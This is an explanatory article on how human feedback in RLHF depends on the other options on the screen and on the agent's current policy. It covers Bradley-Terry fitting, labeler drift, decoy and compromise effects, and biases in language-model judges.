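# How the options shown and the agent's current policy change what human feedback means

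## What feedback is assumed to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each thing the system does. For many tasks, such as summarizing text or controlling a household robot, nobody knows how to write one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from statements that one behaviour is better than another. Engineers have since applied it to simulated robots, video games, image generators and the language models behind chatbots.

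Learning from human feedback usually assumes that a person's answer measures, with some error, how good the output is. But people judge an output by comparing it with the other output on the screen, the outputs they read yesterday, and what the system normally does. If those comparisons affect the answer, labels may go out of date in more than one way as the system improves.

### Ratings, praise and comparisons

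A rating scores a single output. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), paid labelers graded summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Under the rubric for overall quality, a summary got a high score if it was hard to find ways to improve it and a low score if there were many. So even when grading a single summary, the labeler had to think of other summaries that could have been written instead.

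In a cruder and quicker form of feedback, a trainer watches the agent act and sends a positive or negative signal. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) calls this evaluative feedback. Its running example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the trainer gives positive feedback when the avatar jumps over a skull and negative feedback when it runs into one. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply works much the same way.

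In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces allow a tie, ask how much better the chosen output is, or show more than two options. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed raters four at a time. They had found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues give a reason more relevant here, which is that an absolute judgment tends to use the agent's policy as an unstated baseline, whereas a comparison shows the rater a baseline that the experimenter can control. However, each comparison provides little information. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, reports that almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as a supplement.

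### From labels to a policy

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s): the probability of action a in situation, or state, s. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from some point on, usually with later rewards discounted. Two averages of the return recur throughout the subject:

- The state value V^π(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows π from there.
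- The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards.

V is the average of Q over the actions that π would choose, and the difference Q − V is the advantage of the action. The superscript π shows that these values depend on the policy. Suppose the only reward in the game is a key beyond the skull, worth 100 points, and there is no discounting. If the agent's policy goes on to reach the key one time in ten, the jump has an action value of 10. If the policy improves until it succeeds nine times in ten, the same jump has an action value of 90, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

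Language models are usually a simpler case. The prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends there. Q is then the reward of the response, regardless of the policy. V is the average reward of the current policy's responses, so it rises as the policy improves.

Stiennon and colleagues used what is now the standard procedure. They started with a language model trained to imitate human-written summaries. They sampled summaries from it and from other sources, and sent them in pairs to labelers, who chose the better one. They then trained a reward model on the labels (the recorded choices). This network takes a post and a summary and returns a single score. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its summaries scored highly, and could then sample from the new policy and repeat the process. People preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter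 model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x, the model sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two outputs have equal scores, the rater is predicted to pick each one 50% of the time. The predicted chance that she picks the higher-scoring output is 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the total penalty over those choices. With a gap of 1, the penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31, each time the rater picks the higher-scoring output and 1.31 each time she picks the other. The predictions depend only on the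 gaps, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

Most developers also keep the policy close to its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted the term β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] from each summary's score, where π₀ is the initial policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. They did this partly to keep the policy from writing summaries too different from those the reward model was trained on, a problem discussed below as covariate shift.

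### The usual assumption, stated exactly

Each output y to a prompt x is assumed to have a numerical utility, u(x, y). A rater who compares two outputs acts as if she chose the one with the larger u(x, y) + ε, where ε is a random error drawn independently for each output. A rater who scores one output acts as if she placed u(x, y) + ε on the scale. Kaufmann and colleagues show that if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the Bradley-Terry formula above gives the exact probability of each choice.

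What counts is the list of things on which u does not depend. It has no place for the other output on the screen, for what the rater read earlier, for the date, or for the policy the agent is following. A label is a noisy reading of a fixed quantity that belongs to the output alone, given its prompt. With enough labels the noise averages out, and the developer recovers u up to a constant. (If the errors follow the Gumbel curve, the same assumption applied to menus of more than two also implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two options stay put when others come or go. Independent errors of another shape need not have this consequence.)

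The assumption has some support. In the summary project, the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on pairs drawn from a single trained policy, while the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time when comparing a machine summary with a human one. Under the assumption, labelers should split almost evenly on close pairs and agree almost unanimously on distant ones. The results roughly fit that pattern, although the range reflects both the labelers' skill and the difficulty of the pairs. Few specialists take the assumption literally. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", and Lambert says that preferences drift during labeling and depend on context and framing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless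 finds that existing alignment techniques model a person's preferences with one static reward function.

The assumption is already known to be false in general, so it is more useful to know how it fails in a given project. For example, suppose a rater spends a month judging summaries. For the first two weeks, a weak model writes clumsy summaries that contain mistakes. The developers then switch to a strong model, whose summaries are fluent and mostly right. The assumption can fail in three ways here.

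### The rater's answer changes

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a post, one smooth but slightly inaccurate and the other accurate but stiff. In the first week she picks the smooth one, because smooth summaries are rare. In the fourth week she sees the same pair and picks the accurate one, because by then the other summaries she sees are all smooth and she notices errors instead. The probability of the label Y (her choice) given the input X (the pair) has changed, which statisticians call concept shift.

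Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what X includes. Suppose X included the post, the two summaries and the last fifty summaries the rater had read. Her answer given all of that might be stable, and only her reading history would have changed. But reward models don't take reading history as input, so in their training data she gives different answers to the same X.

Detecting the change requires asking the same thing twice. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the standard measure of concept shift is undefined when old and new inputs do not overlap, since it then depends on answers that nobody gave. They propose matching each old input with nearby new ones instead. If a developer sends a rater only weak summaries for two weeks and only strong ones for the next two, the developer cannot tell whether the rater has become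 stricter. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against what they called "labeler drift" by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from their imitation-trained baseline and a human-written one. The rate at which labelers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant. That is decent evidence against a large general drift in their project, but weaker evidence about any particular pair, because opposite changes can cancel in an average.

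### The answers hold but the fitted score moves

Now suppose the rater's preferences never change. She is comparing three summaries of one post, of which A is good, B is middling and C is poor. She works in haste and picks the better summary in any pair 73% of the time, however large the difference. Bradley-Terry scores cannot describe her choices. In that model, a 73% win rate means a score gap of 1. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C and should beat it 88% of the time, but she picks A over C only 73% of the time.

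The scores then depend on which pairs the developer chose to send. While the weak model supplies the opponents, the typical opponent is a summary like C, and A and B get equal scores. Once the strong model replaces it, the typical opponent is like A, and B and C get equal scores instead.

| Pairs compared | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C (set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C, B with C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
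| A with B, A with C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B, B with C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three, equally often | 1.37 | 0.68 | 0 |

The last row is a compromise that predicts 66% for neighbours and 80% for A against C, which is wrong for every pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result that fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the average mismatch between the rater's true choice probabilities and the modelled ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces the rater's answers exactly, the weights do not affect the result on the pairs compared. Otherwise, the weights determine how the errors are distributed across pairs. Haste is one reason that no set of scores may fit exactly, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists another, which is that preferences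 can run in a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A) because a different quality decides each comparison.

In real projects, the weights are often accidental. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 5,404 comparisons between a human summary and one from an early model, and 5,386 comparisons between two summaries from that early model. For later reward models, they kept adding pairs from newer policies, and they say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample.

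### The outputs become unfamiliar

Suppose finally that the rater is steady and that a single score does describe her answers. The reward model can still misjudge the strong model's summaries, because it was trained only on the weak model's. Perhaps the weak model's short summaries left out the main point, so the reward model learned to favor length. If the strong model's long summaries are padded, the reward model will give them high scores even though the rater would mark them down.

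This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes this shift in RLHF. It assumes that the reward model is not flexible enough to match the human scores everywhere. The reward model that best fits the first policy's outputs is then in general not the one that best fits a later policy's, even with unlimited labels on the early outputs.

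How much this matters varies with the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs with policies whose reward model received fresh labels during training. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, fresh labels made almost no difference, perhaps because these simple tasks need little data.

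### Why the diagnosis matters

All three faults produce the same symptom, a mismatch between the reward model's scores and raters' judgments of the current policy, but they need different remedies. After a concept shift, the rater would no longer give the old labels, so the developer has to collect new ones and decide which of her standards to serve. Carroll and colleagues think the choice between standards may have no clean solution. Their example is a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some.

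If the scores depend on the pairs, collecting ten times as many answers about the same pairs will only give the same scores with more confidence. The developer must either choose the mix of pairs deliberately or replace the single score with a preference model, which takes two outputs together and predicts the choice between them.

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, but too few of them cover the outputs the current policy tends to produce. New labels on current outputs would help, though *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) notes that collecting them repeatedly is often intractable. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels, giving more weight to comparisons whose two outputs the current policy is more likely to produce. The proper weight is the probability of the labelled comparison under the new policy divided by its probability under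 the old one. If the rater's chance of giving that answer has not changed, it cancels, leaving only the policies' probabilities of producing the outputs, which the developer can compute. For the rater whose standard rose in the third week, the same weights would count most heavily the comparisons between the weak model's best summaries, which she judged by a standard she has since dropped.

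## How the other options on the screen change a choice

Ziegler and colleagues turned their raters' choices among four responses into scores by assuming that the chance of picking a response with score r is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For three or more, it also predicts how choices change when one response on the screen is replaced by another, and psychologists and economists have been testing that prediction for over sixty years. Most of their experiments used things like beer, cars and rectangles, so applying the results to AI outputs takes some care.

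### Two conditions on choice

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the formula in 1959. Each option i has a positive strength v(i), which in a reward model would be e^r. The probability of choosing i from a menu S is

P(i | S) = v(i) / Σ v(j), where the sum runs over every option j in S.

Dividing A's probability by B's cancels the sum and leaves P(A | S) / P(B | S) = v(A) / v(B), which does not depend on the menu S. This is the constant-ratio form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A rater who picks A twice as often as B when she sees only those two must still do so when C is added. C can take any share of her choices, but it must reduce A's and B's shares by the same proportion.

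Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. Luce's formula implies it, because a new option makes the sum larger and every existing share smaller. The usual assumption of fixed utilities with random errors also implies it, provided the errors don't depend on the menu. If A beats both B and C, it would also have beaten B alone, so A cannot be chosen more often from the larger menu.

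If choices violate IIA, it may therefore mean only that the developer assumed the wrong error distribution. Violations of regularity are more serious, because no fixed utility with menu-independent errors can produce them.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the side effects of a medicine. Answer A scores 70 out of 100 for accuracy and 50 for brevity, while Answer B is shorter but less accurate, scoring 50 for accuracy and 70 for brevity. Raters who see only these two answers split evenly between them. The table uses invented numbers to show how raters' choices might be divided when a third answer is added.

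| Third answer (accuracy, brevity) | A | B | Third | Effect | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – | – | – |
| Much like A (72, 48) | 28% | 44% | 28% | Similarity | IIA |
| Slightly worse than A (65, 45) | 58% | 40% | 2% | Attraction | IIA and regularity |
| More extreme than A (90, 30) | 45% | 30% | 25% | Compromise | IIA |

In the similarity effect, a new answer takes its share mainly from the answer it resembles. Suppose people are evenly split between a short answer and an accurate, long one, and a second accurate, long answer is added. If all three are equally strong, Luce's formula predicts that each will get a third of the choices, which would require some people who prefer the short answer to switch to a long one. The similarity effect may matter most in training, because near-duplicates are common when a developer samples several responses from one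 policy.

In the attraction effect, the new answer is worse than A on both counts but more accurate than B. Almost nobody picks it, but adding it leads more people to choose A. Researchers call the new answer the decoy, A the target, and B the competitor.

In the compromise effect, the new answer is even more accurate and longer than A, so A is now in the middle. A now beats B by three to two. A's share has dropped from 50% to 45%, so regularity holds in this example, though a stronger compromise effect would violate it too.

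### The first experiments

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) disconfirmed regularity, which Luce had described in 1977 as the "only property of general choice probabilities that has not been empirically disconfirmed". In the study, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. In one problem, the target was a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and the competitor cost $2.60 with a rating of 70. The decoy also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40.

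Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but the target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, by about 9 percentage points on average. The gain was 13 points when the decoy extended the range of the target's weaker attribute, as in the beer example, and 4 points when the decoy was worse only on the target's stronger attribute. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The difference in the target's share was then only 3 points, which Huber and colleagues attributed to students repeating their earlier answers.

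Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested two effects of the menu on 372 students. The attraction effect is that people choose an option more often when a worse version of it is added. A $1.90 beer won 31% of choices against a single rival, 43% when a worse version of the beer was added, and 19% when a worse version of the rival was added instead. The compromise effect, which Simonson predicted, is that people choose an option more often when it falls between the others. Options' shares were 17.5 percentage points higher on average when they were in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

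In one of Simonson's tests, students read about three calculator batteries, but one was out of stock, so they could choose only between the other two. They chose the 12-hour battery 66% of the time when the unavailable battery made it the compromise, and 40% of the time when the unavailable battery made its rival the compromise. The unavailable battery could not take choices from the other two, so it affected the results only by changing how students saw those two.

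Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can best defend, and an option that is better than another in every way is easy to defend. Consistent with this, the attraction effect was about 17 points larger among students who expected to justify their choices to the class, although the compromise effect hardly grew. Developers who ask raters to write a reason for each choice may also be strengthening the attraction effect, though writing a reason in a box is somewhat different from explaining a choice to classmates.

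To test whether these effects are limited to shopping, Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, asked students to pick the largest of three rectangles, with height and width in place of price and quality. The two main rectangles had the same area. In the attraction experiment, 53 students each completed 720 trials. The type of decoy that had worked best with beer and cars also worked best here. When it resembled one of the main rectangles, students picked that rectangle 51% of the time and the other main rectangle 45%. When it resembled the other, the split was 56% to 41%. A second group of 62 students showed a clear similarity effect. The compromise effect, tested in a group of 63, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

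Rectangles have no brands or fashions, and the question has a correct answer, so at least some of the effect must come from how people compare things rather than from uncertainty about what they like.

### How robust the effects are

Most of these experiments described options by numbers, which makes it easy to see that one option is worse than another. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (*The Limits of Attraction*, 2014) knew of only five studies that had found the attraction effect with more natural materials. In their own tests, the effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a quality score. Yang and Lynn reported more failures to find the effect that same year.

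Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the failed tests had ignored the conditions the effect needs. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, list four things that can weaken the effect: people already strongly prefer one of the main options, they cannot easily see that the decoy is worse, they differ in how they weigh the attributes, or they like or dislike the decoy. The reply is fair, but these conditions make the effect hard to predict. A developer seldom knows in advance whether raters will notice that one 400-word answer is worse than another in every respect.

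The attraction effect can also reverse. When Spektor and colleagues arranged three rectangles in a triangle instead of a row, people picked the target less often. Rath and colleagues suspected that the decoys were the cause. A decoy should be clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor, and with rectangles the two comparisons were almost equally easy. People judged target against decoy only 8.5 points more accurately than competitor against decoy. With specially designed star shapes, the gap was 18 points and the normal attraction effect returned, even in the triangle arrangement.

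Practice does not seem to remove context effects either. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood had online workers choose between counting jobs, some with many objects per screen and others with many screens. In some blocks the workers then had to do the job they picked. After they had learned what the jobs were like, their choices still depended on the other options shown, but in the opposite direction from the textbook effects. An experienced rater may therefore be just as sensitive to the other options as a new one, and a correction based on the textbook effects could increase the bias.

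Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers combine counts from different menus. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) gives the example of a person who picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times from one menu, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times from another in which the two have swapped roles. The target's share is 60% in the first menu and 40% in the second, which averages 50%, so there is no effect. Many researchers had pooled the counts instead, which gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, and wrongly suggests an effect because the first menu supplied more data. A developer can make the same mistake by pooling labels from menus that were shown different numbers of times.

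Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalyzed five published experiments with 738 participants, giving each menu equal weight. They found an attraction effect in four experiments, a compromise effect in two and a similarity effect in one. In the four with an attraction effect, the target received between 51% and 66% of the choices that went to either main option, where 50% would mean no effect. A stricter test, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, gave at least moderate support for an effect in only four of the fifteen combinations of experiment and effect.

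Pooled choices can also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even when every rater is consistent. Suppose half the raters always want the most accurate answer and half always want the shortest. Adding a near-copy of the accurate answer splits the first group's votes between the two versions but doesn't change the second group's, so the original accurate answer loses votes relative to the shortest one. The attraction effect, where adding an option raises another's share, is harder to explain by pooling, because if adding an option never raises another's share for any individual, it can't do so for the group.

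The attraction effect is real, but often small and sometimes absent or reversed. The evidence for similarity and compromise effects in these experiments is less certain, although raters with different tastes can produce the similarity pattern even if each rater is consistent.

### When the menu is a good reason

A choice that violates IIA or regularity can be reasonable. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, and the diner orders the salmon because he doubts that the place can cook a steak. The waiter then comes back to say that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but he changes his order to steak because he reasons that a kitchen that serves them is probably a good one.

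The economist Amartya Sen gave similar cases in the 1990s. An acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If the invitation had been for tea or cocaine, you would have gone home. Here too you learn something from the extra option, this time about your host. Another of Sen's cases involves no new information. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but would have taken the same apple if there had been two.

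Huber and colleagues cite two more examples of this kind, both from Corbin and Marley. A woman in a small town won't buy a hat if the shop has a second one like it. A diner with a rule against ordering the most expensive dish can order the lobster once the restaurant adds a dish that costs more.

All of these choices violate regularity, but none looks irrational. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. The guest's options are really "take the last apple" and "take an apple and leave one", and described that way, the guest's choices do not contradict each other.

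A person can sensibly redescribe an option when the menu changes only if they would stand by the difference between the menus as a reason for their choice. Without that limit, no pattern of choices would ever be inconsistent. Even the attraction effect would count as consistent, because the buyer could be said to like "beer that is better than the beer next to it". The polite guest would happily explain why they left the last apple. But few people, if told they chose a rectangle because a slightly smaller one of the same shape was beside it, would think the smaller one made theirs larger.

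The same test works for AI answers. Suppose answer A warns that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol, answer B does not, and a rater who knows little about medicine prefers B. She then sees a third, badly written answer that gives the same warning, and switches to A. If the warning is correct and she has learned from it, her new label is better than her old one. The developer should keep the new label and consider how many other labels came from raters who never saw the warning. If the third answer is just a clumsier version of A that adds no information, and she switches because A now looks polished, the developer learns little about A from the new label.

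In practice the two are hard to separate, because people also draw conclusions from what is popular. Huber and colleagues suggested that shoppers might assume that other people buy the decoy, and so infer that its good points matter. *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect* (Mishra, Umesh and Stem, 1993) tested this explanation with beer, cars and television sets and found support for it. The inference is reasonable in a shop, but it can go wrong on a labeling screen. When three of four responses give the same date, a rater may conclude that the date is right, but if all four came from one policy, the three may repeat the same mistake.

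### Side by side or one at a time

Switching from ratings to comparisons also changes which options people see together, and the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that this can reverse a preference. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $20 if it was the larger and $24 if it was the smaller.

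Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000.

Accuracy and completeness in an AI answer, like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionaries, are often hard to judge without a comparison. A rater who sees only one answer, which lists four of a drug's nine side effects, may not know that any are missing, but she will notice a spelling mistake. If Hsee's result carries over to AI answers, ratings of single answers will tend to reward qualities that are visible at a glance, such as tone and layout, while comparisons will give more weight to accuracy and completeness. A second answer therefore gives the experimenter control of the baseline and can also help the rater see what to look for.

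Putting two things side by side draws attention to any difference between them, including trivial ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found this in language models used as judges in place of human raters. They rewrote the response that a judge had liked less in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time in pairwise comparisons, but the order changed only 9% of the time when they scored each response separately.

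They also built pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well, so that the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. Separate scores still reliably distinguished responses that followed the instructions from those that did not, so the judges weren't just giving every response the same score.

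These findings fit together if comparing answers makes their differences more noticeable. A comparison helps the rater see when one answer is more accurate, but if both are equally accurate, the rater chooses based on style. As a policy improves and its responses become more alike in substance, comparisons may therefore reflect style more and accuracy less, even if the raters haven't changed.

It isn't obvious whether a developer should want people to rate answers separately or compare them side by side. Users normally see one answer at a time, so separate ratings may better predict how satisfied they will be. But if a medicine has nine side effects, someone taking it needs to know all nine, even if she can't tell that an answer listing four is incomplete.

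### Language models as judges

Language models now supply many of the labels that people once supplied, and researchers can easily show a model the same pair in hundreds of different sets of options. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to rank three responses, then replaced the third response and asked again. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. The larger model reversed the order less often than the smaller one, and both did so more often when the changing response came first. Some of these reversals are probably ordinary inconsistency on close pairs.

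The order of the responses can influence some judges so strongly that it hides other effects. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models. When they swapped the positions of two responses, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. A judge choosing at random would reverse half the time, so position must have decided many of the verdicts. Any test of how a third option changes a choice therefore has to balance the order first.

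*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the candidates in every possible order. In one example, the models had to hire a nurse. One candidate had three years of decision-making experience and six of patient care, and the other had the reverse. Adding a third candidate with two years and five, worse than the first on both counts, made the first more likely to get the job. This attraction effect appeared for all six occupations in GPT-3.5 and for five in GPT-4, and a warning about decoys did not remove it. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports that several GPT models show similarity, attraction and compromise effects, as well as repulsion, in which the decoy hurts the option it resembles.

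The most careful test is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026). It studies Jev, a commercial model that sorts short texts, such as messages to a bank, into categories and gives each category a probability. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, made 299,463 calls to the model, and ran every menu of categories twice to subtract the model's random variation. Every kind of category they added changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival. Even an absurd category, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted those odds enough to turn an even split into 55–45.

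There was a similarity effect and no sign of an attraction effect. An option resembling the wrong answer took probability from it, which helped the right answer relative to the wrong one. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the right answer's probability only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's formula predicted a fall to about 0.49.

Rajput and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of the other options by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category. The influence almost vanished, but the model picked the right category 8.7 percentage points less often. Seeing the alternatives had helped the model as well as biasing it, which is a reason not to simply replace comparisons with ratings.

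These experiments are enough to show that a developer cannot assume a model's judgment of two responses will stay the same when a third response changes, even though sorting bank messages differs from judging essays and the models in the hiring study are years out of date. They do not show which way the judgment will shift, because GPT-4 exhibited attraction and Jev did not.

### Evidence on people who rate AI outputs

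There appears to be no direct evidence on whether human raters change their minds about two AI responses when a third response shown with them is varied, because no published experiment seems to have tested this.

The closest work is about how consistent raters are in general. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many raters make up their preferences on the spot, especially on questions of value. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Raters who make up their preferences are the ones we would expect the other options on the screen to influence. But the study did not vary those options, and it accepts that raters probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

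Consumer research gives reasons to expect both stronger and weaker context effects in human feedback. Raters often lack strong views about the responses they compare, which should make context effects larger. But responses are long texts that differ in many ways, more like drinks people taste than beers described by two numbers, which should make the attraction effect weaker. The similarity effect is very likely to occur, because it requires only that raters have different priorities and that some responses resemble each other, and most projects meet both conditions.

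A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show raters two responses along with a third that is a near-copy of the first, a worse version of the first, or a worse version of the second, and shuffle the positions. They would also have to repeat some sets of options unchanged to measure how often raters contradict themselves anyway. Apart from these repeats, each rater should see a given pair only once. When Huber and colleagues asked the same students twice, memory seems to have reduced the effect from 9 points to 3.

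## What a learner infers when it mistakes the choice set

Even a perfectly consistent rater can mislead a learner that is wrong about the options she had. Sometimes the learner has the complete list but counts several versions of one answer as different answers. Other kinds of feedback come with no list, so the learner has to guess what else the person could have done.

### Counting copies as separate answers

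Suppose an AI guesses people's favourite pet, and half of them love dogs and half love cats. People split evenly between "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" to the list should leave "dog" with half of the choices and give "cat" and "feline" a quarter each. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this example of the similarity effect to show where Luce's formula fails. With equal scores for all three words, the formula predicts a third each. Scores that match the three-way split get the two-way split wrong.

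Xu and colleagues generalize the example into what they call a dichotomy model, with two types of people and two categories of message. Each person picks at random from the messages in the category she likes, so the pooled choices violate IIA.

To see how this affects training, they collected answers to one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. GPT-4 also played the raters. It was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an answer it could learn from the other 70%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the options were one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

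Xu and colleagues then trained one reward model on 800 choices from pairs and another on 800 choices from sets of four. The first predicted about 70% of new pairwise choices correctly, the best any fixed score could do when raters split 70–30. The second was right less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

If 70% of raters prefer the GPT-4 style and split evenly among its three copies, each copy gets 23.3% of the choices and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. A logit model (Luce's formula with strengths e^r) fits these shares exactly by scoring the GPT-3.5 style higher by ln(0.30/0.233), or about 0.25. The model would then predict that 56% of raters would choose the GPT-3.5 style in a pairwise comparison, but only 30% would. Training on pairwise comparisons would instead have scored the GPT-4 style higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

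The two results differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. In general, showing m copies of a style lowers its fitted score by ln m. With three copies of the majority's preferred style, the minority's style gets the higher score whenever the majority is under 75%, because a third of the majority's votes is then less than the minority's total.

Real menus vary, because the developer samples them from a policy. Suppose the policy writes the majority's preferred style with probability q, and each menu has k responses. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training produces a policy that writes only the minority's style if the majority's share of raters is below

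F = (q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k).

F is the average share of majority-style responses on screens that show both styles. The majority's style therefore comes out ahead only if raters choose it more often than random picking from the same screens would. In menus of four from a policy with q = 0.8, more than 66% of raters must choose it. In one of the paper's simulations, 60% of raters preferred the usual style of such a policy. Training on pairs reinforced that style, but training on larger menus eliminated it.

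This makes the meaning of a vote depend on how good the policy already is. When raters choose from four options and 70% of them prefer one style, that style scores higher until the policy writes it about 88% of the time. After that, the other style scores higher, although no rater has changed her mind.

The experiment used one prompt and simulated raters whose instructions practically guaranteed the result, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens with people. The failure occurs only if raters care more about the difference between styles than about differences within a style. Still, four samples from one policy often resemble each other, and larger menus are common in some products. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one or writes her own.

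### Why pairs mostly escape

A pair can include a response and its copy, or the response and its rival, but not all three. For k = 2, the formula for F gives one half under any policy, so a simple majority decides. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that a choice between two options satisfies IIA trivially, because there is no third option to change the odds.

Developers with larger menus can break them into pairs. According to *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025), the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had people rank several responses and then turned each ranking into every possible pair. Xu and colleagues suggest this conversion as a rough remedy, but whether it works depends on what the raters reported. In the Oppenheimer example, a majority rater's full ranking puts all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer, and a minority rater's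 puts them all below it. Each rater contributes three pairs that compare the two styles, so those pairs split 70–30, as they should.

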